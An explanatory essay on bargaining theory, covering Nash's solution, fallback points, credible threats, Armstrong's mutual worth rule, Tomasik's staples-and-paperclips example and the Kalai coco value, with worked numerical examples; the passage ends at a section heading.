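# Bargaining leverage and credible threats when agents with different goals divide a growing pie

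## Bargains, fallbacks and threats

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating. The parties may be a buyer and a seller, a union and an employer, two states, or two artificial agents with different goals. Each prefers some agreement to none, but wants the agreement to favour its own side. Much depends on leverage, the ability to move the agreed split by changing what the other side gets without a deal. Threats are the obvious source of leverage. Another is help that one side could easily give but can refuse. For example, Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), imagines an agent that wants only staples but could fit a rival's paperclips inside them. Theorists disagree about how far either kind of leverage does, or should, move a bargain.

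### The bargaining problem

An example from Nalebuff's *Split the Pie* (2023) contains most of what the theory needs. Anju has $5,000 to deposit for a year and can earn 1%, or $50. Bharat has $20,000 and can earn 2%, or $400. If they pool their money, the bank will pay 3% on the $25,000, or $750. To get the better rate, they must first agree on how to divide the interest.

A side's fallback is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. Economists also call it the disagreement point or the threat point. Here Anju's fallback is $50 and Bharat's is $400. An agreement would give them $750 to divide, which is $300 more than their fallbacks combined, and this $300 is the surplus. The possible agreements are all the ways of dividing the $750, including those that leave some of it unclaimed. The frontier is the set of outcomes at which neither side can gain without the other losing. Here it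 is a straight line along which the two shares add up to $750. Neither will accept less than their fallback, so Anju's share must be between $50 and $350.

Dollars are an adequate measure of what Anju and Bharat want, but many bargains concern things without a price. For these, economists use utility, a number that expresses how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. They usually measure it with gambles. Teaching slides from Goshen College (2025) use this question: at what probability of winning $10 would you be indifferent between the lottery and a certain $5? For someone who answers 60%, $5 is worth six tenths as much as $10. The method fixes only the relative size of the gaps between one person's outcomes. Multiplying all of that person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes none of the person's choices, so these utilities can't be used to compare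 Anju's satisfaction with Bharat's.

Money can get around the difficulty. If each person values each extra dollar as much as the last over the range in question, a dollar that Anju hands to Bharat lowers her utility by a fixed amount and raises his by a fixed amount. This is called transferable utility, because one side can pass utility to the other at a constant rate. It makes the frontier straight and lets us speak of "the surplus" as a single sum.

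### Nash's solution

Many people would divide the $750 in proportion to the deposits, giving Anju $150 and Bharat $600, a 3% return for each. Nalebuff objects that only the extra $300 should be divided. Alone, Bharat could get $400 and Anju $50, but neither can get any of the extra $300 without the other. Since both are equally necessary to it, Nalebuff would split the $300 equally, which gives Anju $200 in total and Bharat $550.

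*Testing the "Theory of the Pie" approach to Negotiation*, a trial registration by Ayres, Cain and Nalebuff (2023), includes a variant that shows the weakness of the proportional rule more clearly. In this variant, the bank pays only 2% on the pooled money, or $500. Proportional division gives Anju $100 and Bharat $400, so Bharat has no reason to sign, because he would have earned $400 alone. Splitting the $50 surplus equally gives them $75 and $425, and both gain.

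The formal argument for halving is older. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He set each person's utility from no cooperation at zero, so that all other utilities measure gains over the fallback. He also let the two agree on lotteries between deals, which fills in any gaps between the available outcomes. He then looked for a rule that would pick one outcome from any such problem while meeting four conditions, or axioms.

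One axiom is efficiency. The parties do not settle on an outcome if both prefer another available one, so Anju and Bharat will not leave any of the $750 with the bank. Another is symmetry, which requires that the two gain equally when the possibilities are the same for both. Nash took this to express their equal skill. A third concerns scale. The units of utility are arbitrary, so changing one party's units must not change the actual deal.

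The remaining axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that two people still choose the same deal when some of the other possible deals are ruled out. If Anju and Bharat would settle on $200 and $550, they would still do so after the bank announced that no depositor in a joint account may receive more than $600, since their deal is still allowed. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who regard a deal as fair should be willing to agree in advance to rule out some of the others.

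Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback. If x is Anju's share and y is Bharat's, they maximize

(x − 50) × (y − 400), where x + y = 750.

Let g be Anju's gain. Bharat's gain is then 300 − g, and the product g × (300 − g) is largest when g is 150. Anju receives $200 and Bharat $550, the split Nalebuff proposed. The product of gains is 22,500, compared with 20,000 under the proportional split.

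The proof starts from the outcome with the largest product of gains, with the units of utility chosen so that each side's gain there is 1. No possible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of the first would have a product above 1, but the largest possible product is 1. The possible outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set with one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry together leave only the point (1, 1) as the solution. That point is also in the original set, so by the independence axiom it is the solution there too.

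Equal gains in dollars are specific to bargains with transferable utility. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of their gains is 60, and no other trade gives a larger one. The two gains can't be compared to tell who did better, because the scales have no common unit.

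Tomasik gives an example in which animal welfarists and deep ecologists compete for complete control. The welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so their expected values without a deal, which are their fallbacks, are 20 and 80. The frontier curves outward because a compromise can protect what each side cares about most. If the welfarists get x, the ecologists can get as much as 100 − x²/100. The product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks is highest when the welfarists get close to 34 and the ecologists close to 88, which are gains of about 14 and 8.

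### What a change in the fallback is worth

With transferable utility, the solution reduces to a formula that anyone can apply by hand. Each side takes its own fallback plus half the surplus. For Anju this comes to

half of (total + own fallback − other's fallback),

or half of 750 + 50 − 400, which is 200. If her fallback rises by $1, her share rises by 50 cents. If Bharat's fallback falls by $1, her share also rises by 50 cents. This half-unit rule is the basic arithmetic of leverage. For the purpose of the split, it makes no difference whether a side improves its own prospects or damages the other's.

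| Situation | Anju's fallback | Bharat's fallback | Surplus | Anju gets | Bharat gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 50 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 550 |
| Anju finds a better rate elsewhere | 100 | 400 | 250 | 225 | 525 |
| Bharat's own rate gets worse | 50 | 350 | 350 | 225 | 525 |
| Both lose 50 without a deal | 0 | 350 | 400 | 200 | 550 |

Only the difference between the two fallbacks affects the split, so an equal loss to both leaves it unchanged, as the last row shows. A side can therefore gain from an action that would hurt itself, if it would hurt the other side more.

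Lecture slides from AGSM, an Australian business school, apply the same arithmetic to a wage dispute over $1,000 a day. If neither side can earn anything during a strike, the wage is $500. If the workers can earn $300 in other jobs, it rises to $650. If management can also hire replacements and still make $500, it drops to $400. The workers may then picket more intensively, which cuts their outside earnings to $200 and management's profit to $300. Because management's fallback falls by more than theirs, the wage given by the formula rises to $450.

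When the frontier is curved, a one-point change in a fallback no longer changes a side's payoff by exactly half a point. On Tomasik's curve, the welfarists gain about 0.4 points by raising their own fallback from 20 to 21, and about 0.6 by lowering the ecologists' from 80 to 79. Both changes still help the welfarists, as they would on a straight frontier, but here lowering the ecologists' fallback helps them more than raising their own.

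Nash's 1950 problem, however, excludes such harm, because it covers only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Anju can look for a better bank, but she cannot make Bharat's worse. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

### Threats, promises, warnings and refusals

A threat, in the broad sense, is a declared intention to leave the other side worse off unless it agrees. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used the word more narrowly, for a declared intention to do something that the speaker would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If the speaker would have good reason to act anyway, Schelling preferred to call the statement a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because calling them is in her interest.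 If she says that she will shoot, she is making a threat. Both are threats in the broad sense, and both can be credible. A credible threat is one that its maker would carry out if the other side refused, either by preference or because it is bound to.

A promise also ties a party to a future action, but the other side wants the action to happen and can usually release the party from it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that bargains need promises wherever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. If the joint deposit is in Anju's name, Bharat will not put in his $20,000 unless she can bind herself to pay him his $550 at the end of the year. A corporation benefits from the legal right to be sued for the same reason, since nobody would lend to a firm if no court could enforce its promises. Threats and promises are often needed together. A kidnapper's threat to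 kill brings in no ransom without a believable promise to release the hostage after payment.

A plain refusal to deal is different again, because it relies on the existing fallback and does nothing to lower it. If Anju says she will deposit her money alone unless she gets $200, Bharat loses the chance of a gain, but he still has the $400 he would have had if they had never met. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, an online discussion of Schelling's book, however, lists refusing to trade as a threat alongside beating someone up or ruining a reputation.

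A threat can shape a bargain without anyone carrying it out. Suppose Anju could spend $20 on a complaint that would tie up Bharat's deposit and cost him $100 in interest. If both expect her to file it after failed talks, the fallbacks become $30 for her and $300 for him. The surplus grows to $420, and the Nash solution gives Anju $240 and Bharat $510. She gains $40, half the difference between the damage to him and the cost to her. Because they agree, she never files the complaint or spends the $20. Schelling wrote in the 1956 essay that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The other side is less likely to refuse when it is more certain that punishment would follow.

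Once Bharat has refused, the complaint can no longer influence him, and Anju would rather keep her $20. If he foresees this, he can ignore her threat. She therefore needs a commitment, a step that binds her to a future action she might otherwise not take. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A reputation can also make a threat credible. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has future claims to consider.

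A commitment can also back a demand for a specific outcome. In the calculation above, Anju's threat changes the fallback, and the two then bargain as equals over what is left. Suppose instead that she can irrevocably commit to filing the complaint unless she gets $400. Bharat then gets $350 if he accepts and $300 if he refuses, so he does better to accept. Schelling contrasted this kind of demand with Nash's theory, in which the threatener shifts the point of no agreement but does not insist on a particular outcome. In Nash's theory, a threat helps its maker only if carrying it out would hurt the victim more than the maker, but a binding ultimatum can succeed even if its maker would suffer more. Schelling's example is the driver of a new car who threatens to smash an old one.

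Even when they bargain on Nash's terms, Anju and Bharat must first settle which fallback to use in the calculation. They both know that Anju could file the complaint and that she would prefer not to. Her share is $200 if the fallback is what each would earn by walking away peacefully, and $240 if it is what would follow if she carried out the threat.

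## The staples and paperclips example, and the view that power sets the split

Anju and Bharat could each fall back on a bank, but rivals who both want the whole of something have no such default. If two states claim the same province, or two movements want to write the same law, what each gets without a deal depends on who would win. This suggests a simple settlement in which each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning. Tomasik treats this chance as the main variable in dividing a compromise, and the staples and paperclips example starts from it.

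### Settling near the odds

The argument for this rule relies on fighting being wasteful. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), describes two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. Either can start a fight instead. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100, so a fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

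The general version is just as short. Let p be A's chance of winning and let the prize be worth 1. If fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, A can expect p − a from a fight and B can expect 1 − p − b. Both therefore prefer a settlement whenever A's share is between

p − a and p + b.

The share p is always inside this range. As long as fighting causes both sides some loss, both do better to divide the prize in proportion to their odds of winning than to fight over it. An equal split can fall outside the range. If A has an 80% chance of winning and each side loses a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, whoever wins, A expects 70% from a fight and will refuse half. Tomasik concludes that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, even though many people feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

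The same reasoning applies outside war. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows equally and avoid injury. Tomasik also cites a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should redirect some of their opposing spending to a cause they both support. Dividing by power requires the parties to agree on how much power each has, which may be difficult if one charity achieves more per dollar and the other does not want to admit it by accepting a ratio other than one to one.

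Fearon's result needs three assumptions. The states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They can divide the prize as finely as they need to. Neither likes gambling for its own sake. Wars still happen, and most of Fearon's paper is about why states that could settle fail to do so.

Risk aversion strengthens the case for settling. If both sides would rather have half of the prize for certain than an even chance of all of it, they have a reason to settle even if fighting would use up no resources. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. A small but certain share of the universe would satisfy her, while a fight might leave her with nothing. An agent could have the opposite preference if it wanted to build one giant happy brain and valued it by the square of the matter in it. If M units of matter are at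 stake, a certain half is worth M²/4 to this agent, but an even chance of all of it is worth M²/2, so it would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

A side's power in this argument includes both its present money, influence and technology and how much these are likely to grow, since both affect its chance of winning. Tomasik would not want the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle early for small concessions, because it is small now but could become much larger. Start-up founders face a similar choice when they can sell now or hold out for a better offer, and holding out is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

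Both theory and experiment give the view some support. In a formal model by Powell (1996), war is least likely when the distribution of territory mirrors the distribution of power, and it generally becomes more likely as the two diverge. *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining* describes a laboratory game with two stages of bargaining, followed by a conflict with a random outcome if the players failed to agree. Players with better odds of winning demanded more, but the odds had less effect than the theory predicts. A significant proportion of the games also ended in conflict, where the theory predicts none. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) likewise found that bargained outcomes reflected the players' unequal fighting strengths. When the players chose their own demands, however, conflict was more likely between unequal opponents than between equal ones, whereas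 the imbalance would make no difference if everyone settled according to their odds of winning.

Tomasik reads Fearon as putting the settlement at roughly each side's chance of winning. Fearon's own result is looser, because it gives a range around the odds and does not pick a point within it. In the $100 example, any share from just above $30 to just below $70 will do. Nash's solution does pick a point, the middle of the range, which gives A

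p + (b − a)/2.

This equals p only when fighting would cost both sides the same. If it cost A $10 and B $30, A would get $60 of the $100, although each side would still be equally likely to win. Fearon also measures costs relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares more about winning has lower relative costs, and the formula gives it a larger share.

### The example without nesting

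In Tomasik's example, one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. They compete to control Earth's future light cone, which is everything that could ever be reached from Earth. The paperclip side has twice as much power, so its chance of winning everything is 2/3 and the staple side's is 1/3. Unequal costs play no part in the example.

Tomasik represents each agent's values as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the weight the agent puts on each thing it could care about. With paperclips listed first and staples second, the paperclip side's vector is (1, 0) and the staple side's is (0, 1). Adrian Hutter had suggested to Tomasik that the length of a vector could represent the number of people who hold those values. Tomasik lets it represent their power instead, and adds the two vectors together:

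2 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1).

Read as a ratio, the sum puts 2/3 of the matter into paperclips and 1/3 into staples, the same as the odds of winning.

According to a footnote in the essay, this compromise benefits neither agent. The two goals are mutually exclusive, since matter that becomes a staple can't also become a paperclip. If both agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average number they can expect, a guaranteed third of the matter is worth as much to the staple side as a one-in-three chance of all of it. The same is true of the paperclip side and its two thirds. In Fearon's terms, both costs are zero and the range is a single point. The power view is exactly right about this case, but only because there is no surplus to bargain over.

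### Armstrong's mutual worth rule

Tomasik uses the vector (2, 1) as a rule for dividing matter. If the two agents instead used it as a shared goal and agreed to maximize 2 × paperclips + staples, all the matter would become paperclips, because each unit of matter counts for 2 as paperclips and only 1 as staples.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, proposed a bargaining rule that combines goals in this way, aiming for one that a powerful party would accept. In Armstrong's example, the New Republic, which commands a galaxy, meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they put their utilities on some standard scale and weight them equally, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production will go to pleasing the slug. Armstrong also objected that Nash's solution ignores the relative power of the two players.

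Armstrong calls the alternative the mutual worth bargaining solution. It works in three steps:

1. Set each side's utility to 0 at the default, the outcome without a deal.
2. Set it to 1 at the outcome that side would choose if it controlled the other's decisions as well as its own.
3. Choose the outcome with the largest sum of these rescaled utilities.

The rule scales each side's preferences so that the gain from controlling the other side counts as one point. Controlling the slug would bring the New Republic at most one more leaf, so the rule magnifies everything the New Republic wants. Controlling the New Republic would bring the slug a galaxy's worth of leaves, so the rule shrinks the slug's preferences. The New Republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum.

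Armstrong does not discuss staples and paperclips, but the rule can be applied to them. If each side by default controls matter in proportion to its power, the paperclip side could gain 1/3 of a unit by controlling the staple side's matter, so the rule multiplies paperclips by 3. The staple side could gain 2/3 of a unit, so the rule multiplies staples by 3/2. The weights are 2 to 1, as in Tomasik's vector, and all the matter becomes paperclips. The staple side gets nothing, although it could have had 1/3 of a unit without a deal.

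In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai pointed out that if two agents both value resources linearly, the rule gives everything to the one that owns more, even if the difference is tiny. Another comment gives an example. Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100, each values every dollar equally, and they can only give each other money. Bob could gain $1,000 by controlling Alice, and she could gain $1,100 by controlling him. Because he has less to gain, the rule gives his dollars slightly more weight than hers, and he ends up with all $2,100. If Alice had started with $1,101, she would have ended up with everything instead.

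Such a sharp reversal gives people reason to turn down gains. Suppose Alice is slightly richer than Carol, and someone offers money to both of them but more to Carol. If Alice accepts, Carol becomes the richer one and takes everything, so Alice should refuse.

The rule can also favor an agent for being indifferent rather than powerful. In another of the commenters' examples, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Bob has no more power than Alice, but he has little use for more than he already has. Controlling Alice's unit would be worth very little to him, so the rule weights his preferences heavily, and he gets 1.9 of the two units.

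Armstrong accepted the arithmetic but replied that any rule that maximizes a sum will almost always pick one end of a straight frontier. Most real preferences have diminishing returns, which curve the frontier and make this less likely. Armstrong also argued that agents who know nothing about their future partners should accept some losses. They are about as likely to gain from an unequal deal as to lose from it. Because the rule maximizes the total, they can expect more on average than under a rule that protects each side in every bargain.

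This defence depends heavily on ignorance. Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to meet Carol, who is slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who has almost nothing. She then has a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of gaining very little. Armstrong agreed that she would prefer Nash's solution in this case.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents who can't communicate might still compromise. Treutlein rejects Armstrong's rule because it does not guarantee that every participant gains. He also sees no special merit in maximizing a sum, since every point on the frontier, including Nash's solution, maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. Armstrong therefore still has to justify these particular weights.

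Both rules share another weakness, so it gives no reason to prefer Nash. Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that a player who knows everyone's preferences can manipulate either rule by lying. The player understates the value of every other outcome until only the desired one still seems better than the default, and both rules then select it.

### Paperclips inside staples

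Tomasik next supposes that staples can be designed to hold paperclips inside them, but not the reverse. The staple side wouldn't bother to include paperclips by default, but it can offer to do so if it gets more than 1/3 of the resources. In the PDF version of the essay, Tomasik explains that the paperclip side might accept because the nested paperclips make the pie larger, so it can get less than 2/3 of the total and still have more paperclips than before.

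The design gives the staple side something it can do for its rival or refuse to do. The odds of winning a fight have not changed, and the staple side has not threatened to damage anything. Tomasik concludes that the compromise depends on bargaining leverage as well as on the power ratio.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on trade between groups with different moral views, uses the term "hybrid good" for something that serves two goals with the same resources. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members have plenty of both. Tomasik's staples are also a hybrid good.

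Forethought doubts that hybrid goods will be common between agents whose goals are linear in resources, like those of Tomasik's two agents. If each goal has its own very specific best use of matter, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more than each side could separately. Even similar goals may be hard to combine. Two people who value worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. The nesting design is therefore a generous assumption, although it makes the effect of leverage easy to calculate.

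### The Nash solution with nesting

Tomasik does not calculate how far the split would move. The following calculation, which is not from his essay, applies Nash's solution to one unit of matter that can become either one unit of staples or one of paperclips.

Let s be the share of the matter that goes to staples. Let k, the nesting ratio, be the quantity of paperclips that fit inside the staples made from one unit of matter. Assume that the same metal serves as both staple and nested paperclip, so the nested paperclips need no extra matter, and that nesting leaves the staple side no worse off.

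A deal then produces s units of staples. It also produces 1 − s units of ordinary paperclips and ks units of nested ones, for a total of

paperclips = (1 − s) + ks = 1 − (1 − k)s.

When a unit of matter moves from paperclips to staples, the paperclip side loses 1 − k units of paperclips instead of a whole unit.

The fallback comes from the odds. If the two sides fight, the staple side can expect 1/3 of a unit of staples and the paperclip side can expect 2/3 of a unit of paperclips. There are no nested paperclips in this fallback, on the assumption that the staple side nests them only as part of a deal. The gains from a deal are then

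staple side: s − 1/3

paperclip side: 1 − (1 − k)s − 2/3 = 1/3 − (1 − k)s.

Nash's solution maximizes the product of these two gains. The product is zero at s = 1/3, where the staple side gains nothing, and again at s = 1/(3(1 − k)), where the paperclip side gains nothing. Between these points it follows a parabola, which peaks exactly halfway:

s = ½ × [1/3 + 1/(3(1 − k))] = (2 − k) / (6(1 − k)).

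This holds for values of k up to 0.8, where all the matter goes to staples.

At k = 0.5, the formula gives s = 1.5/3 = 1/2. Half of the matter becomes staples, with a quarter of a unit of paperclips inside them, and the other half becomes ordinary paperclips. The staple side gets 1/2 of a unit and the paperclip side gets 3/4. The table compares this with other possible deals at the same nesting ratio.

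| Matter to staples | Staples | Paperclips | Staple side's gain | Paperclip side's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, without nesting | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, with nesting | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5/12 | 5/12 | 19/24 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/96 |
| **1/2** | **1/2** | **3/4** | **1/6** | **1/12** | **1/72** |
| 7/12 | 7/12 | 17/24 | 1/4 | 1/24 | 1/96 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

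The half-surplus formula from the bank example gives the same answer once both sides' gains are in a common unit. Along the frontier, each extra unit of staples means giving up half a unit of paperclips, so one paperclip counts as two staples. The fallbacks are then worth 1/3 and 4/3, or 5/3 together, and every deal with full nesting is worth 2. The surplus is therefore 1/3. Each side gains half of it, which is 1/6 of a unit of staples for the staple side and 1/12 of a unit of paperclips for the paperclip side. As in Nash's barter example, the larger number does not mean that the staple side did better.

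The power view is right that power sets the fallback, and the fallback has a large effect on the result, so power still matters when one side has leverage. If the odds of winning were even, each side's fallback would be 1/2. With the same nesting ratio, the Nash solution would then give 3/4 of the matter to staples and leave the paperclip side with 5/8 of a unit of paperclips.

However, the odds can't determine which mutually beneficial deal the two sides will choose. At k = 0.5, both sides gain from any deal that gives staples more than 1/3 and less than 2/3 of the matter. They could keep the original division of matter and add the nesting, which would raise the paperclip side to 5/6 of a unit. The staple side would neither lose nor gain, so it has no reason to agree when it can ask for more.

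Armstrong's way of counting power does not settle the question. With paperclips weighted at 2 and staples at 1, the sum at k = 0.5 is 2 × (1 − s/2) + s, which equals 2 for every value of s, so the rule ranks all the deals equally. If slightly more paperclips fit inside each staple, the rule would give all the matter to staples and leave the paperclip side with little more than half a unit, which is less than its fallback.

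A defender of the power view could argue that power should govern the division of the gains as well as the fallback, but the staple side would still get more than 1/3 of the matter. The paperclip side would get two thirds of the surplus and the staple side one third, which would give 4/9 of the matter to staples and leave the paperclip side with 7/9 of a unit of paperclips. The split of matter stays at the power ratio only if the staple side receives nothing in return for nesting. The objection to weighting the gains by power is that the odds already determine the fallback, and that a deal needs the consent of both sides, which was Nalebuff's reason for splitting the bank's extra interest equally.

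## The view that every available threat counts

The Nash calculation for staples and paperclips assumed that if talks failed, each side would only turn whatever matter it could win into its own product. But the staple side may have other options, some of them possibly worse for the paperclip side. Nash's 1953 theory includes all such options. Each side chooses what it would do without a deal based on how that choice would affect the bargain.

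### Nash's game of threats and demands

Nash derived the new solution in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. Sechiyama, in *On the Nash Solution*, describes the model as a game with four stages:

1. Each side chooses a threat, which is the action it will take if the two sides' demands clash.
2. Each side tells the other its threat.
3. Each side states the payoff it demands, without knowing the other's demand.
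4. If some available outcome satisfies both demands, each side gets what it demanded. If none does, both carry out their threats.

The two sides make decisions only at the first and third stages. They have no choice at the fourth, because Nash assumes their threats bind them. A threat in this game can be peaceful, and Anju's could be to deposit her $5,000 alone.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the demands. Suppose Anju and Bharat have both chosen peaceful threats, so that their fallbacks are $50 and $400 and the bank will pay $750 on a joint deposit. If Bharat demands $600, Anju does best to demand $150, because the demands would clash if she asked for more and she would give money away if she asked for less. If Bharat demands $500, she does best to demand $250. Any two demands that add up to $750 and leave both sides better off than their fallbacks are an equilibrium,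 a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Many pairs meet this condition, so the game so far does not predict a particular split.

Nash narrowed the possibilities by adding a little uncertainty about how much is available. Demands that add up to slightly more than $750 might then succeed, but the chance of a deal falls quickly as the total rises. An extra dollar lowers that chance by the same amount whoever asks for it, but the side that stands to gain more loses more if the deal fails. If Anju's demand would bring her $200 more than her fallback and Bharat's would bring him $100 more than his, she has more reason to be cautious than he does. Their demands settle only when the two gains are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the gains approach $150 each, which is the solution from Nash's 1950 paper. When the frontier is curved, the same reasoning leads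 to the outcome with the largest product of gains.

Anju and Bharat can therefore predict the split that will follow from any pair of threats, and at the first stage each chooses a threat for its effect on that split. With transferable utility, only the difference between the two fallbacks affects the split. Anju wants her fallback minus Bharat's to be as large as possible and Bharat wants it to be as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game.

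In a zero-sum game, each side has a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, that guarantees it a certain result whatever the other side does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guaranteed results are the same number, called the minimax value of the game. In the contest over threats, Anju has a threat that keeps the difference in fallbacks from going below this value, and Bharat has one that keeps it from going above. Neither side can improve its share by switching away from these optimal threats, and if there are several optimal pairs, they all lead to the same split.

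### Threats that would hurt their maker

Under this reasoning, a threat doesn't have to be good for the side that makes it. Sechiyama's example is a market with two sellers of mineral water, who have no production costs. The price is 10 minus twice their combined output. If each seller maximizes its own profit and takes the other's output as given, each sells 5/3 units and earns about 5.56. If they cooperate, they sell 2.5 units in total and earn 12.5, or 6.25 each.

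Each seller's optimal threat, however, is to put 2.5 units on the market. If both carried it out, their combined output of 5 units would drive the price to zero and neither would earn anything. Suppose that one seller makes this threat while its rival threatens only to go on competing normally, with an output of 5/3. The threat lowers the seller's own fallback from 5.56 to 4.17, but it lowers the rival's further, from 5.56 to 2.78. The Nash solution then gives the seller 6.94 and the rival 5.56, which is no more than the rival would earn from ordinary competition. The rival therefore needs an equally drastic threat. When both sellers make one, their fallbacks are equal and each gets 6.25, as it would have if neither had threatened anything.

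Threats do not cancel out when only one side has a good one. Treutlein gives an example with a curved frontier. If the two players fail to agree and pursue their own interests, each gets 3, and the Nash solution based on that fallback gives each 4. But one player can lower its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. With this threat as the fallback, the threatener gets 4.75 and the other player gets 2.5. The threatened player accepts because 2.5 is better than −3, but it would have received 3 if the two had never negotiated.

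### The coco value

Other theorists derived similar solutions in different ways. Howard Raiffa, also in 1953, imagined an arbitrator who starts from the two sides' hypothetical threats and finds an outcome that improves on them for both. Reinhard Selten's 1960 dissertation derived a value from axioms for games in which the players move in turn. In 1963 John Harsanyi derived Nash's solution in another way and extended it to more than two players. In 1972 Harsanyi and Selten distinguished variable threats, which the players choose and commit to, from fixed threats, where the situation determines what happens without an agreement. Since then, the solutions of Nash, Raiffa and Selten have been known as variable-threat solutions.

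Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, showed that all the major variable-threat solutions for two players coincide when utility is transferable. Each solution then gives both players their fallback payoffs plus an equal share of the surplus from cooperating. Because every solution assigns the same payoffs to any given pair of threats, the same threats are best under all of them.

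Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and Ehud Kalai, a game theorist, called the common solution the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It comes from splitting a game into two simpler ones. Suppose that some combination of actions pays one side a and the other side b. These payoffs can be rewritten as

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2.

The term (a + b)/2 is the same for both sides, so it describes a team game in which they want the same thing. The term (a − b)/2 is half of one side's lead over the other, so it describes a zero-sum game in which each side tries only to come out ahead. The coco value gives each side the best result in the team game, then adds the minimax value of the zero-sum game to one side's payoff and subtracts it from the other's.

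In the working-paper version, Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate the formula with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses either the airport, where customers buy 40 hot dogs a day, or the beach, where they buy 100. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2. If they choose the same place, each sells half the hot dogs there.

| Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Profits in dollars | Team game: half the sum | Zero-sum game: half of vendor 1's lead |
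|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 20 and 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Airport | Beach | 40 and 200 | 120 | −80 |
| Beach | Airport | 100 and 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Beach | Beach | 50 and 100 | 75 | −25 |

The best result in the team game is 120, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach. In the zero-sum game, vendor 1 wants the number in the last column to be high and vendor 2 wants it to be low. Vendor 1 can keep it at or above −25 by going to the beach, and vendor 2 can keep it at or below −25 by also going there. The coco value is therefore 120 − 25 = $95 for vendor 1 and 120 + 25 = $145 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 1 earns $40 at the airport, and vendor 2 earns $200 at the beach and pays vendor 1 $55.

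The half-surplus formula gives the same answer. If both vendors threaten to go to the beach, their fallbacks are $50 and $100. An agreement raises the total from $150 to $240, and each vendor gets half of the extra $90.

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both would go there anyway if they had no agreement. Because the best threat here is also the most profitable thing to do, the example shows how the formula works but not what is controversial about it.

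Better information also counts as an advantage. Suppose beachgoers buy 200 hot dogs on a sunny day and none on a cloudy day, and sunny and cloudy days are equally likely. If neither vendor knows the forecast, the values are still $95 and $145. If only vendor 1 knows it, vendor 1's value rises to $115 and vendor 2's stays the same. If only vendor 2 knows it, vendor 2's value rises to $175 and vendor 1's falls to $85. The vendors earn more together in that case, but vendor 1 gets less because vendor 2's advantage in the zero-sum game has grown.

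The coco value counts every threat, but it also accounts for how much carrying out the threat would hurt the player who makes it. Kalai and Kalai compare two small games in which only player 1 has a choice. In both games, the friendly action gives each player 2, and the hostile action reduces player 2's payoff to 0. In one game, player 1 still gets 2 after the hostile action, and the coco value is 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. In the other, the hostile action would reduce player 1's payoff far more than player 2's. The coco value is then 2 for each, so player 1 gains nothing from the threat. An older method, which Robert Aumann used in 1961, compares only the payoffs that each player can secure alone. It gives player 1 a payoff of 3 in both games, since player 1 can always secure 2 and player 2 can't secure more than 0. This method doesn't reflect that, in the second game, player 1 can't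 both secure 2 and punish player 2.

### Withholding and destroying paperclips

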